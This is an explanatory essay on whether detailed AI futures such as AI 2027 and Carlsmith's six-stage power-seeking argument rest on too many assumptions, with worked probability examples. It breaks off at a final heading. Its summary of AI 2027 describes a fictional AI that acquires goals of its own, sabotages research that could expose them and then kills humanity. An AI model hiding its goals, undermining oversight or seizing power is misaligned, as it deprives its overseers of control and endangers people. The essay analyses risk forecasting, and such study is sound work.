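# The objection that detailed AI scenarios are too elaborate and rest on assumptions that cannot be justified

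## What detailed AI scenarios are and what critics object to

A detailed AI scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence might develop from the present, specifying events, actors and often dates. Researchers and think tanks write such accounts mainly about transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Past cases offer little to extrapolate from, so the writers work through one or more imagined courses of events. Critics repeatedly object that these accounts are too elaborate to be likely and rest on assumptions that nobody can justify, yet are persuasive because of their detail. Herman Kahn, who brought scenarios into military planning, was already answering a version of this objection in the 1960s, before it was applied to AI.

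### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a course of events leading from the present to some future state. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. "By 2030 an AI system will do most office work, probability 20 per cent" is a forecast that doesn't describe how this would happen. A hospital manager who writes up an imaginary Sunday-night power cut for a staff exercise has written a scenario without claiming anything about how likely it is. Much of the trouble with detailed AI scenarios comes from texts that are both scenarios and forecasts.

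Two terms from probability theory are necessary for what follows, and a bus will do to explain them. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 30 per cent, and the bus runs late on half of rainy days and on a tenth of dry ones. The "half" is a conditional probability: the probability of one claim (the bus is late) on the supposition that another is true (it rains). The joint probability is the probability that both are true, and it comes from multiplying:

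P(rain and late) = P(rain) × P(late, given rain) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The probability that two claims are both true can never exceed the probability of either one alone. But the bus can also be late on a dry day, which adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and brings the total chance of a late bus to 22 per cent. Someone deciding whether to leave home early needs that total, because the 15 per cent covers only one way the bus could be late.

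*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, follows the planning literature in calling a scenario plausible if it can happen, whether or not it is likely. This definition includes a bus running late on a dry day but excludes impossible events, such as a bus arriving before it has set off. Planners in this tradition treat all the scenarios they prepare as equally plausible and do not rank them.

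Scenario planning began in the 1950s with Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. As Millett recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. Kahn and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario, in a chapter now online as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, as an attempt to set out "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". The oil company Shell carried the method into business. Pierre Wack, one of the two men who shaped Shell's approach, writes in *Scenarios* (1985) that the forecasts corporate planners had relied on worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s and then began to fail, sometimes dramatically.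 Shell's planners sent senior executives their first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971, as Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers recount in a Harvard Business Review article (2013) circulated by Salzburg Global. These ranged from producer states restricting supply to a world with no crisis and continued growth. Shell's leaders had therefore already thought through a disruption when the embargo came in October 1973, though Wilkinson and Kupers claim only that the planners envisioned the turmoil "to some extent".

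### The three forms

Critics raise this objection to three kinds of writing about AI: a single story with dated events, an argument that needs every one of its stages to hold, and a set or long list of cases.

The best-known dated story is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI systems to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI help. In February 2027 China steals the weights (the model's learned numbers) of OpenBrain's best system, and the race tightens. An AI that outperforms the company's best programmers arrives in March, and by December there is one much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The AI also acquires goals of its own and starts to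 sabotage research that could expose them. A whistleblower leaks the warning signs, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings, both described in its published summary. In the race ending, the US government deploys the AI throughout the military and policymaking, and the AI oversees a rapid build-up of robots and then kills humanity with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a design that people can monitor and builds a superintelligence loyal to the committee, which happens to use its power in a way that is largely good for the world.

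On its website, *AI 2027* calls its story a best guess, gives predictive accuracy as its goal, and says it recommends neither ending. It also calls the story one of many possible futures and describes its task as impossible. The preface to the PDF edition concedes that "much of this is guesswork". A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, while their medians (the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened) were somewhat later.

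Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave a fuller account in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. On the large points, such as timing, misalignment (AI developing goals its makers did not intend) and government involvement, they wrote roughly what they thought most likely. On smaller points they forced themselves to be specific, knowing they would probably be wrong. Lifland recalled assigning a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%" to the particular goals that the story's AI develops. He uses "plausible" as a matter of degree, close in meaning to "probable", whereas the planners use it as a yes-or-no judgement that makes no claim about likelihood. A reader who confuses the two senses can mistake a claim that something could happen for a claim that it probably will.

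The team also did not just write down the most likely event for each month. Lifland pointed out that if a drastic event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome for any given month is that nothing drastic happens. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent, if the months are independent. A scenario built from the most likely outcome for each month would therefore contain fewer drastic events than its writers expect.

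In an argument in required stages, the author names an outcome, lists the conditions that must all hold for it to happen, gives each a probability conditional on the ones before, and multiplies these to get a stage estimate. Such an argument has no characters and few dates. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe has this form. Sceptics can produce a stage estimate as easily as people who are worried.

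The remaining form is the scenario set, a group of alternative futures, or branches, prepared together so that a planner can test a plan against each. A planning workshop typically produces three to five. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published a set of this kind on advanced AI. Software can search far more possibilities. Abdelwahed and colleagues took six countries, which make 15 pairs. Each pair is either at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable combinations. Their program started from January 2021, allowed at most five events, and returned eight narratives. Long lists of ways AI could go wrong raise the same questions as a scenario set, though nobody has turned them into stories.

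### One objection, four claims

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a strong version of the objection in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He calls the story a house of improbable longshots and reduces it to eight conditions, giving each a "generous" 5 per cent chance. He then multiplies these as if they were independent and gets about four chances in a hundred billion. He chose the 5 per cent and assumed independence for illustration, without deriving either, so the result illustrates how quickly multiplication shrinks a probability but is very little evidence about AI. Marcus also thinks the story uses thriller techniques where it should offer evidence, and he cites the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people judge probabilities badly when a description is vivid and concrete. He thinks the story's graphs, too, rest on largely fictional numbers.

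Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, defended it in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news. He conceded that "the more claims you add on, the less likely it gets", and he put the probability of literally this scenario at "extremely small". But he argued that events will broadly resemble the story, and that writing it taught the team things they would otherwise have missed. In one of their war games, players had advanced AI build a reliable lie detector. Two governments could then check each other's leaders every day for treaty violations, which made possible a treaty that had looked unenforceable. To counter false certainty, Kokotajlo wants more people to write more scenarios, though a contest the team ran for them drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

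The critic and the defender agree on the arithmetic but still disagree about the scenario, perhaps because the objection contains at least four claims.

- **A detailed future is improbable.** This is a claim of probability theory about the exact course of events described, every element of it together. It leaves open how likely the same end state is by other routes, just as the bus can be late without rain.
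- **Detail makes a future seem probable.** This one is psychological. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings paper on AI and security planning, state it flatly: the more events a scenario contains, the more likely it will seem.
- **The assumptions and numbers lack support.** Here the question is one of evidence, and the answer can differ from one part of a text to the next. The *AI 2027* authors themselves describe their story as much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where they mostly extend existing trends, than afterwards. They thought AI's rise past human ability during 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than they depict. A separate model of AI timelines stands behind their dates, and critics have gone after that as well.
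- **A long list imitates completeness.** Many cases can share one unexamined premise. Montgomery and Nelson repeat Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was a highly unlikely way for a war to begin.

Any of these can be true while the other three are false. A railway dispatcher who uses excellent records to write out tomorrow's traffic minute by minute will almost certainly get some minute wrong, so her exact sequence is improbable. But her figures are well supported, her colleagues know not to trust them to the minute, and she offers no list of alternatives that could be mistaken for a complete one. A buyer may read a detailed account of a routine house sale that is well documented at every step and 90 per cent likely as a whole, and find it so vivid that he puts the probability at 99 per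 cent. The only problem there is the effect of detail on his judgment. An astrologer who announces that share prices will rise next year is probably right, since they rise in most years, and she may convince nobody, but she has no support for saying it. A doctor may name five common and well-documented causes of a headache, and the patient may weigh them correctly against one another but wrongly think there is no sixth.

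Answering one claim therefore does not answer the others. Kokotajlo's candour about the arithmetic does not stop readers from overrating the story, and better data on computing power would not make a list of cases more complete.

### What the scenario is offered as

How much each claim damages a scenario depends on what the author offers the scenario as. Kahn and Wiener answered critics who thought scenarios were so divorced from reality as to be misleading. They replied that a scenario is not a predictive device, that critics could hardly be sure it was divorced from a reality nobody yet knew, and that anyone who found a particular scenario unrealistic should criticise that one rather than the method. *AI 2027* cannot use the first part of this reply, because it was meant as a prediction, so improbability matters. It is fair to test it on the claims meant as most likely, which are the timing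 and overall shape of events. Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election in the story, but Kokotajlo says nobody should read much into that, and a criticism that rested on it would be a poor one.

Other authors offer a scenario as a possibility worth preparing for, as military planners routinely do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text language models mostly drafted under human direction, recommends treating AI forecasts in the same way. It notes that an attack like that of 11 September 2001 calls for comprehensive planning even if planners think it unlikely. If the stakes are high enough, then, a low probability is not by itself an objection. Probability still matters, because preparation takes money and attention. Montgomery and Nelson cite the "one percent doctrine" as a warning, since American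 officials who treated a 1 per cent chance of a threat as a certainty became fixated on Iraqi weapons programmes.

A scenario's probability matters least when the scenario serves purely to test a plan. In 2001, the Dark Winter exercise put American policymakers through an imaginary smallpox attack. By Montgomery and Nelson's account, it exposed a lack of surge capacity in medical facilities and conflicts between state and federal authorities, and those weaknesses were real whether or not such an attack was likely. Wack had a similar purpose at Shell. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Case study*, he wanted to change the mental model managers used to make decisions. An unsupported assumption still does harm in such an exercise if it steers the players away from the weakness that matters. A set of tests that all examine the same part of the plan does harm too.

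The *AI 2027* team has since also used a scenario to recommend a policy. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as the team's account of what should happen instead, the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the team explicitly recommending such a deal. A critic who calls that future improbable is mostly doubting that the two governments will follow the recommendation.

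## What a chain of assumptions is worth

The claim that a detailed future is improbable rests on the chain rule, which extends the multiplication in the bus example to any number of claims. For three claims it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Each claim added to a scenario multiplies its probability by another factor, which can lower the probability but never raise it. This applies to AI scenarios too. People make mistakes in estimating these factors. To estimate the tenth properly, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which the first nine claims have come true and judge how likely the tenth would be there.

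### Ten claims at 90 per cent

If ten claims are each 90 per cent likely and are independent, so that learning whether one is true does not change the probability of the others, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For twenty such claims it is about 0.12. A reader who thinks each sentence of a twenty-sentence story is 90 per cent likely, independently of the rest, should therefore put the odds against the whole story at about seven to one.

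Claims about AI progress are seldom independent, though. Suppose progress will turn out either fast, with probability 0.8, or slow. In the fast world each of the ten claims holds with probability 0.99, and in the slow world with probability 0.54. Each claim is still 90 per cent likely overall, since 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.9, and a forecaster who considered them one at a time would notice no difference from the independent case. But the chance that all ten hold is now

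0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.54¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

which is twice the earlier figure. For twenty claims it is 0.65, where independence gave 0.12. Most of the doubt about the long story is really one doubt, about whether progress will be fast.

The chain rule gives the same answer. The first claim has probability 0.9. If it comes true, the probability of the fast world rises from 0.8 to 0.88, which raises the probability of the second claim to 0.94. If the claims keep coming true, the third has probability 0.96 and the tenth has 0.99. Someone who uses 0.9 for every claim multiplies correctly but fails to update each probability on the earlier claims having come true.

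The separate probabilities don't determine the joint probability. Ten claims at 0.9 each can have a joint probability as high as 0.9, if they are either all true or all false, or as low as zero. In a race between ten equally matched runners, for example, each has a 90 per cent chance of not finishing last, but the chance that none of them finishes last is zero. Dependence can therefore make a scenario less likely as well as more likely. A story that requires a government alarmed enough to take over an AI company, but too complacent to slow it down, may be less likely than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests.

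### The exact story and the futures it stands for

Low probability in full detail is not enough to discredit an account of the future, because the true account would have a low probability too. Any account of a real decade, if it gives enough names and dates, describes something that was extremely improbable beforehand. Similarly, any shuffled pack of cards is in an order that had about one chance in 8 × 10⁶⁷ of coming up, but this is no reason to doubt that the pack is in that order. Nor is that figure useful to a gambler who wants to know whether the top card is red, as it is in half of all possible orders.

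Before multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's claims, a critic needs to know which claims the conclusion requires. One way to find out is to remove a claim and see whether the conclusion still follows. One conclusion drawn from the race ending of *AI 2027* is that a hurried race could leave an AI with unintended goals in control. This doesn't require China's theft of model weights in February 2027, because a Chinese company that caught up through its own research would also tighten the race. It doesn't require the bioweapon either, since the AI only needs some means of getting its way. The automation of AI research is harder to remove, because without it events would move more slowly and officials would have more time to respond. The conclusion fails altogether if nobody builds an AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended.

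A scenario's conclusion often depends only on a weaker version of a specific claim. Lifland gave perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the AI acquiring the particular goals it has in the story, but the conclusion requires only that it acquire some goals its makers would have rejected, which is much more likely. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a story contains thirty independent details, each with a probability of 0.8. The chance that every detail is right is about one in 800. If the conclusion depends on only four of them, the chance that all four are right is 0.41, and there may be other ways to reach the same outcome.

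The weakness of this reply is that "something broadly like this" can stretch until it fits almost any outcome, at which point it is no longer a forecast. Anyone who defends the class of futures instead of the exact story should name in advance the claims that define that class. Which assumptions matter also depends on the conclusion being drawn. The theft of the weights only illustrates an argument about unintended goals, but anyone who cites the story as a reason to spend money on security at AI companies needs the theft, or something close to it.

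### Carlsmith's six premises

Someone who argues in required stages does this sorting in advance, by listing only the claims the conclusion is supposed to need. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the best-known example, written while Carlsmith was at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He asked how likely it is that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science or persuasion, and that make plans and understand fairly accurately how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

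Open Philanthropy then asked a dozen people to review the draft, and most of them gave their own probabilities for the stages. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of Ben Garfinkel, one of the more sceptical reviewers, and of Lifland and Kokotajlo, who later worked together on *AI 2027*. Each figure is conditional on the stages above it having come true.

| Stage, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
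|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 30% | 65% | 77% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 15% | 75% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 80% | 95% |
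| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 44% |
| Overall probability the person gave | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 65% |

Lifland and Carlsmith gave the same figures for the first and last stages. Lifland's figures for the four between were higher by factors of about 1.1 to 2, and these moderate differences compound to make his result six times Carlsmith's. The twelve reviewers as a group differed far more. Seven put the risk between 0.4 and 12 per cent. Nate Soares, who merged the later stages into one, put it above 77 per cent. The philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002 per cent, mainly because he gave the third stage a probability of 0.1 per cent and the fifth 0.5 per cent. When careful readers of one report reach answers more than a millionfold apart, the method has shown where they disagree rather than measured the risk.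 That is closer to what Carlsmith wanted, since he said he was offering numbers chiefly to make disagreement productive.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his own estimate was unstable. When he used low-end and high-end estimates for every stage, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he revised it to over 10 per cent, at least double the figure he had published thirteen months earlier.

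He also raised several doubts about the procedure. People may fail to imagine what would follow if the earlier premises were true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise lowers the answer. And the conclusion could be true even if some premise is false. To address the first two doubts, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. That is weak reassurance because, as he acknowledged, he had set out to keep his numbers consistent across the versions and was already used to thinking in six premises. The three-premise version would be a better test if somebody who had never seen the longer one assigned the probabilities.

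One of his remaining doubts is close to the objection about elaborate scenarios. Apart from any particular premise, the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such visions generally turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. He tried to allow for this in his estimates, but said he had done so only hazily.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

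Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who is prominent for warning of AI catastrophe, thinks staged arguments go wrong so regularly that he named the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes him on two cases. In the first, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into "six stages of doom". The second was Jeff Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of later revival, would work.

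Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people fail to condition each stage on the earlier ones. They multiply the probabilities they would give each stage today, or they suppose the earlier stages true but don't update their beliefs enough. He thinks Silver was probably judging the later primaries with the beliefs he held before any voting. But if Trump had won everything up to March, those beliefs about the electorate would have been shown to be mistaken, and the later stages should then have looked much easier. Writing 0.9 on all ten lines in the fast-and-slow example is the same mistake. Yudkowsky adds that an imagined surprise seems to shift people's beliefs less than a real one.

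He also thinks people avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. The resulting error is large even when each number looks reasonable. If six stages each deserve 0.9, their combined probability is 0.53, but a cautious 0.75 for each gives 0.18, a third of the right answer. Longer chains soon require numbers that look overconfident. For twenty-four steps to reach 0.9 overall, each needs about 0.996. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* noticed that a sceptic can exploit this without saying anything false. Nobody objects when an author leaves out a condition such as "the universe has not been destroyed by a freak of physics", but adding ten such conditions at a modest 99 per cent each lowers the overall probability by about 10 per cent.

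Moderate probabilities at each stage can therefore combine into a very confident conclusion. A reader of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that giving catastrophe a 5 per cent chance means being 95 per cent confident that no such catastrophe will come before 2070, which he thought was an awful lot of confidence. It may still be the right amount, but a person who would hesitate to state it directly should ask how six tentative estimates produced it.

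Finally, Yudkowsky says people neglect alternative routes, so that they treat as required a stage that events could skip. How much this matters depends on how many of the futures that reach the conclusion pass through every stage, because

P(conclusion) = P(all stages and conclusion) ÷ P(all stages, given the conclusion)

If nearly every such future passes through all the stages, the divisor is close to 1 and the product of the stages is close to the true probability. If half of them skip a stage, the true probability is double the product. Carlsmith suggested that a laboratory might build dangerous systems from scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or that someone might accidentally deploy a system that nobody found attractive to deploy. He guessed that such routes added another one or two percentage points. This implies that he expected something like 70 to 85 per cent of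 these catastrophes to satisfy all six premises, and on that view including the neglected routes corrects the result without overturning it. The correction is small partly because his conclusion nearly implies some of his stages, such as the one in which it becomes possible to build advanced AI.

Kaufman accepted that the three mistakes are real but denied having made them. Each of his cryonics estimates assumed that every earlier step had gone right, and he had said so in a footnote. For instance, he had thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a person would prove too expensive, because a society able to scan a frozen brain would probably have very cheap computing. He put physical revival, the one serious alternative to scanning, below 0.1 per cent because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He conceded that a first version had so many "other" categories that the chance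 of failure for miscellaneous reasons had reached 75 per cent. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work, had set a threshold in advance, and would have signed up if his estimate had cleared it.

Kaufman's broader defence was that staging often works. Businesses estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the shares who get through each step, and Kaufman says they do much better this way than by guessing the final rate. He offers no figures, but the claim is believable, because a shop can count how many people reached the checkout and what fraction of them paid, and so measure each conditional probability. Carlsmith's fifth stage assumes that badly aligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Nobody has records of that happening, so the probability has to be imagined, and the website example gives much less support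 to multiplying imagined rates than measured ones. Yudkowsky's case is also thin, with one election and one blog post as its examples, and Kaufman ended by asking readers for more cases of success or failure.

The reviews of Carlsmith's report offer a little evidence on whether splitting a forecast into stages lowers the estimate, because some people gave both a staged answer and a direct one. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel said that the 0.4 per cent implied by his stages had surprised him, and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of per cent. He and Carlsmith were both open to the idea that the number of stages had biased him downwards. Kokotajlo's stages multiply to 44 per cent, but he put the overall figure at 65 per cent and gave the multiple-stage fallacy as a reason for the gap. Both direct answers were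 higher than the staged ones, as Yudkowsky would predict, but two people are very few, and neither case shows which answer was nearer the truth.

Reviewers who were pessimistic about one stage also tended to be pessimistic about others. The six stages can be paired in 15 ways, and the reviewers' estimates were positively correlated in 13 of those pairs. One explanation is that reviewers based all six estimates on a few broad hunches. Someone who expects sudden jumps in AI ability, for example, will probably think both that safe systems are hard to build and that society will have little time to correct a failure. If that expectation is wrong, it will skew their estimates for several stages.

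This is weak statistical evidence. The 15 correlations come from the same dozen or so people, so they are not independent. Soares had merged some stages, and the calculation split his high figures evenly among the parts, which by itself raises the correlations. A correlation between people's opinions also does not show that the events themselves are linked. Still, the result fits what the fast-and-slow example suggests. If a sceptic reaches the fifth stage and the first four have all turned out contrary to his expectations, he should doubt whatever made him sceptical about all of them, but very few people do this when they fill in a form.

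In the discussion of his *Draft report*, Carlsmith agreed that these were real questions but still defended breaking claims into parts, since an undivided claim can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He has a point, because a forecaster who gives only a "30 per cent chance of catastrophe" has made the same assumptions about incentives, safety and society's response without showing them to the reader.

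### The opposite error

An argument from many routes can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose somebody lists six ways an outcome could come about and argues that at least one will probably happen. If the routes are independent and each has probability 0.02, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 0.11. If each has probability 0.1 instead, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 0.47. An error of eight percentage points per route, which is hard to notice when all the numbers are small, has multiplied the result by about four. The cause is again the reluctance to go near 0 or 1, but here it inflates the answer. People who argue this way often give no numbers and just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough. Without numbers, it is harder to catch both this inflation and a separate effect called unpacking, in which listing the ways something could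 happen makes it feel likelier.

Common causes also affect a list of alternative routes, but they lower the chance that at least one succeeds. Imagine that all six routes require an AI that can escape its overseers' control, which has probability 0.2, and that given such an AI each route succeeds half the time. Every route still has probability 0.1 on its own, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or just under 0.2, where independence gave 0.47. So someone who assumes independence when there is a shared cause will tend to underestimate the chance that every claim in a chain holds and overestimate the chance that at least one route on a list succeeds.

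An author can partly choose which of the two forms an argument takes. Soares thought Carlsmith had the structure the wrong way round, and that survival is what needs many things to go right. Lifland similarly argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith asks how to avoid a catastrophe when he could ask how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He suspected that Carlsmith's framing lowers everyone's estimates. Either framing is logically valid. "Humanity survives every year of the century" is a chain of a hundred claims, and its denial, "catastrophe comes in some year", is a list of a hundred routes. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so a forecaster can check the numbers by estimating both survival and catastrophe in stages. If the results add up to 0.4 or 1.6, at least one set of numbers is wrong.

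### Bentham's Bulldog and his critics

These arguments got another airing after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis about superintelligent AI. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, replied with a staged estimate. He gave a 90 per cent chance that people ever build superintelligent AI agents. He put the chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe at 30 per cent, and the chance that more sophisticated methods then fail as well at another 30. He allowed 40 per cent for the world not shutting AI down after an alarming near miss, and 80 per cent for the AI being able to kill or disempower everyone. The product is

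0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 per cent, which he called an insane level of risk even though it made him a rosy optimist by the standards of people who study the question. He had first put the last stage at 70 per cent, and raised it after learning that an advanced AI might be able to run on a personal computer instead of needing a data centre. That moved the total from about 2.3 per cent to 2.6. Readers could see exactly which belief had been wrong and what it was worth, which is a real advantage of working in stages.

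He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought he had avoided it, because he estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. He contrasted his case with Silver's. A candidate who has won three stages will very likely win the rest, but a badly aligned AI may still face better safety methods or a frightened public. One reader objected that errors in the separate estimates are probably correlated, and asked why he combined them as though they were independent. Multiplying conditional probabilities does not assume independence, so the objection holds only if the numbers were not really conditional.

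Max Harms, who researches AI alignment at MIRI, objected in his 2026 reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, that the third stage of Bentham's Bulldog's argument relies partly on a kind of method that the second stage supposes has failed. The second stage supposes that training with human feedback has not made the AI safe, but the third stage's reasons for optimism include steering the AI's drives by reinforcement learning. Harms also asked why these were two stages, when a single stage for "some safety method works", at 91 per cent, would cover both. The result is the same, but few people would give a figure of 91 per cent for that if asked directly. A reader answered that Bentham's Bulldog had used human feedback as shorthand for present-day methods in general, and Harms conceded that much of his criticism of the second stage might then not apply. The third stage is still open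 to criticism, because if the second stage covers everything in use today, even more of the methods listed in the third stage must be supposed to have failed already.

A small model shows how much the total can rise when one failure makes another more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that making AI safe has a 75 per cent chance of being easy and a 25 per cent chance of being hard. Ordinary training and the better methods each fail 10 per cent of the time if it is easy and 90 per cent of the time if it is hard. Before either is tried, each has a 30 per cent chance of failing, which is the figure Bentham's Bulldog uses. But if ordinary training failed, the probability that the problem is hard would rise from 25 to 75 per cent, and the better methods would then have a 70 per cent chance of failing. Replacing his second 0.3 with 0.7 and keeping his other numbers raises the total from 2.6 to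 6 per cent.

Harms also criticised a passage where Bentham's Bulldog defends his total by taking "the outside view on each step", meaning a judgment from general experience without going into the particulars. Harms illustrated the problem with humanity's chance of surviving the next century. A 99 per cent chance of surviving any one year might seem a fair outside view, but over a hundred years it implies a 63 per cent chance that humanity is destroyed. If the century is instead divided into ten decades, with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each, the chance of destruction falls to about 10 per cent. The estimate depends mostly on how the century is divided, so the outside view should be applied to the whole question, or to stages that have a track record.

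Harms's complaint about missing routes to catastrophe was weaker. He named deliberate misuse, the gradual displacement of people by AI, a single rogue system that holds humanity to ransom, and things nobody has thought of. Bentham's Bulldog had already given a separate estimate of perhaps 8 per cent for catastrophe from AI by other means, so the 2.6 per cent was never his estimate of everything that could go wrong. Readers can easily miss this when they see only the smaller number.

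Harms also applied his opponent's method of multiplying probabilities to the chance that a near miss would save the world, which Bentham's Bulldog had put at 60 per cent. For that to happen, the AI has to do something frightening, people have to notice, they have to band together, they have to win, and then they have to keep the technology banned more or less permanently. Five steps at 80 per cent each come to 33 per cent. A reader of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that if doom needs many things to happen, safety needs only one of them not to. That is logically correct, but it doesn't establish how likely safety is, since each way of being safe can itself require many things to go right. Harms's 33 per cent is also as suspect as any other product of middling guesses. Neither man's calculation settles the dispute, but the exchange narrowed it to whether the failure of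 ordinary safety training would be strong evidence that the better methods will fail too.

### Where multiplication counts

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's claims counts against the scenario when three conditions hold: the conclusion requires every claim, each probability was estimated by someone who supposed the earlier claims were true, and other routes to the conclusion are few or have been included. Carlsmith's argument comes fairly close to meeting the first and third conditions, but it is doubtful that it meets the second. *AI 2027*, read as an exact story, trivially meets all three because it requires every detail, but whether events match it exactly matters to hardly anyone. Most of the details can be left out of the multiplication if the claim is only that something broadly similar will happen.

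A critic can also make a simpler argument that avoids most of these difficulties. The whole chain can be no more likely than the least likely claim it requires, however the claims are linked. The philosopher David Wallace, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave only 10 per cent to the first stage, that the relevant AI systems become feasible by 2070. His estimate for the whole argument therefore can't exceed 10 per cent, and he doesn't need any conditional probabilities to show this. The same reasoning applies to Marcus's eight longshots at 5 per cent each. If even one of them is required and really is that unlikely, the scenario has at most a 5 per cent chance, and Marcus has a serious objection that he could defend with evidence about that one condition.

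## Why added detail makes a future seem more likely

Adding a claim to a scenario can never raise its probability, but it can raise the probability that people assign to it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named the mistake of judging a combination of claims more probable than one of the claims alone the "conjunction fallacy". They tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. Most concerned personalities, illnesses or games, but a few were forecasts.

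### Forecasts with and without a cause

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in 1983, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the effect of a few high answers, was 0.14 per cent in the first group and 0.47 per cent in the second. Any future containing both events also contains the suspension, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high.

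The gaps for the other forecasts were smaller but in the same direction. The analysts put the chance of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and the chance of that fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 per cent. Among 245 Canadian students, those who read about a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people put its chance at 2.2 per cent, while those who read about a Californian earthquake causing such a flood put the chance at 3.1 per cent.

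These results show that the groups' answers are inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth. Suppose one person estimates the probability that a shop will be closed next Monday, and another estimates the probability that Monday is a public holiday and the shop will be closed. The second person may give the higher probability because the question reminded her of the holiday. The first would raise his estimate if he remembered it too. Similarly, the forecasters who read only about a diplomatic break may have guessed too low because they overlooked Poland. Kokotajlo said that writing scenarios also brought up possibilities his team would otherwise have missed. Tversky and Kahneman allow that people may overestimate events that fit a familiar pattern, underestimate the others, or both.

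### Judging by fit

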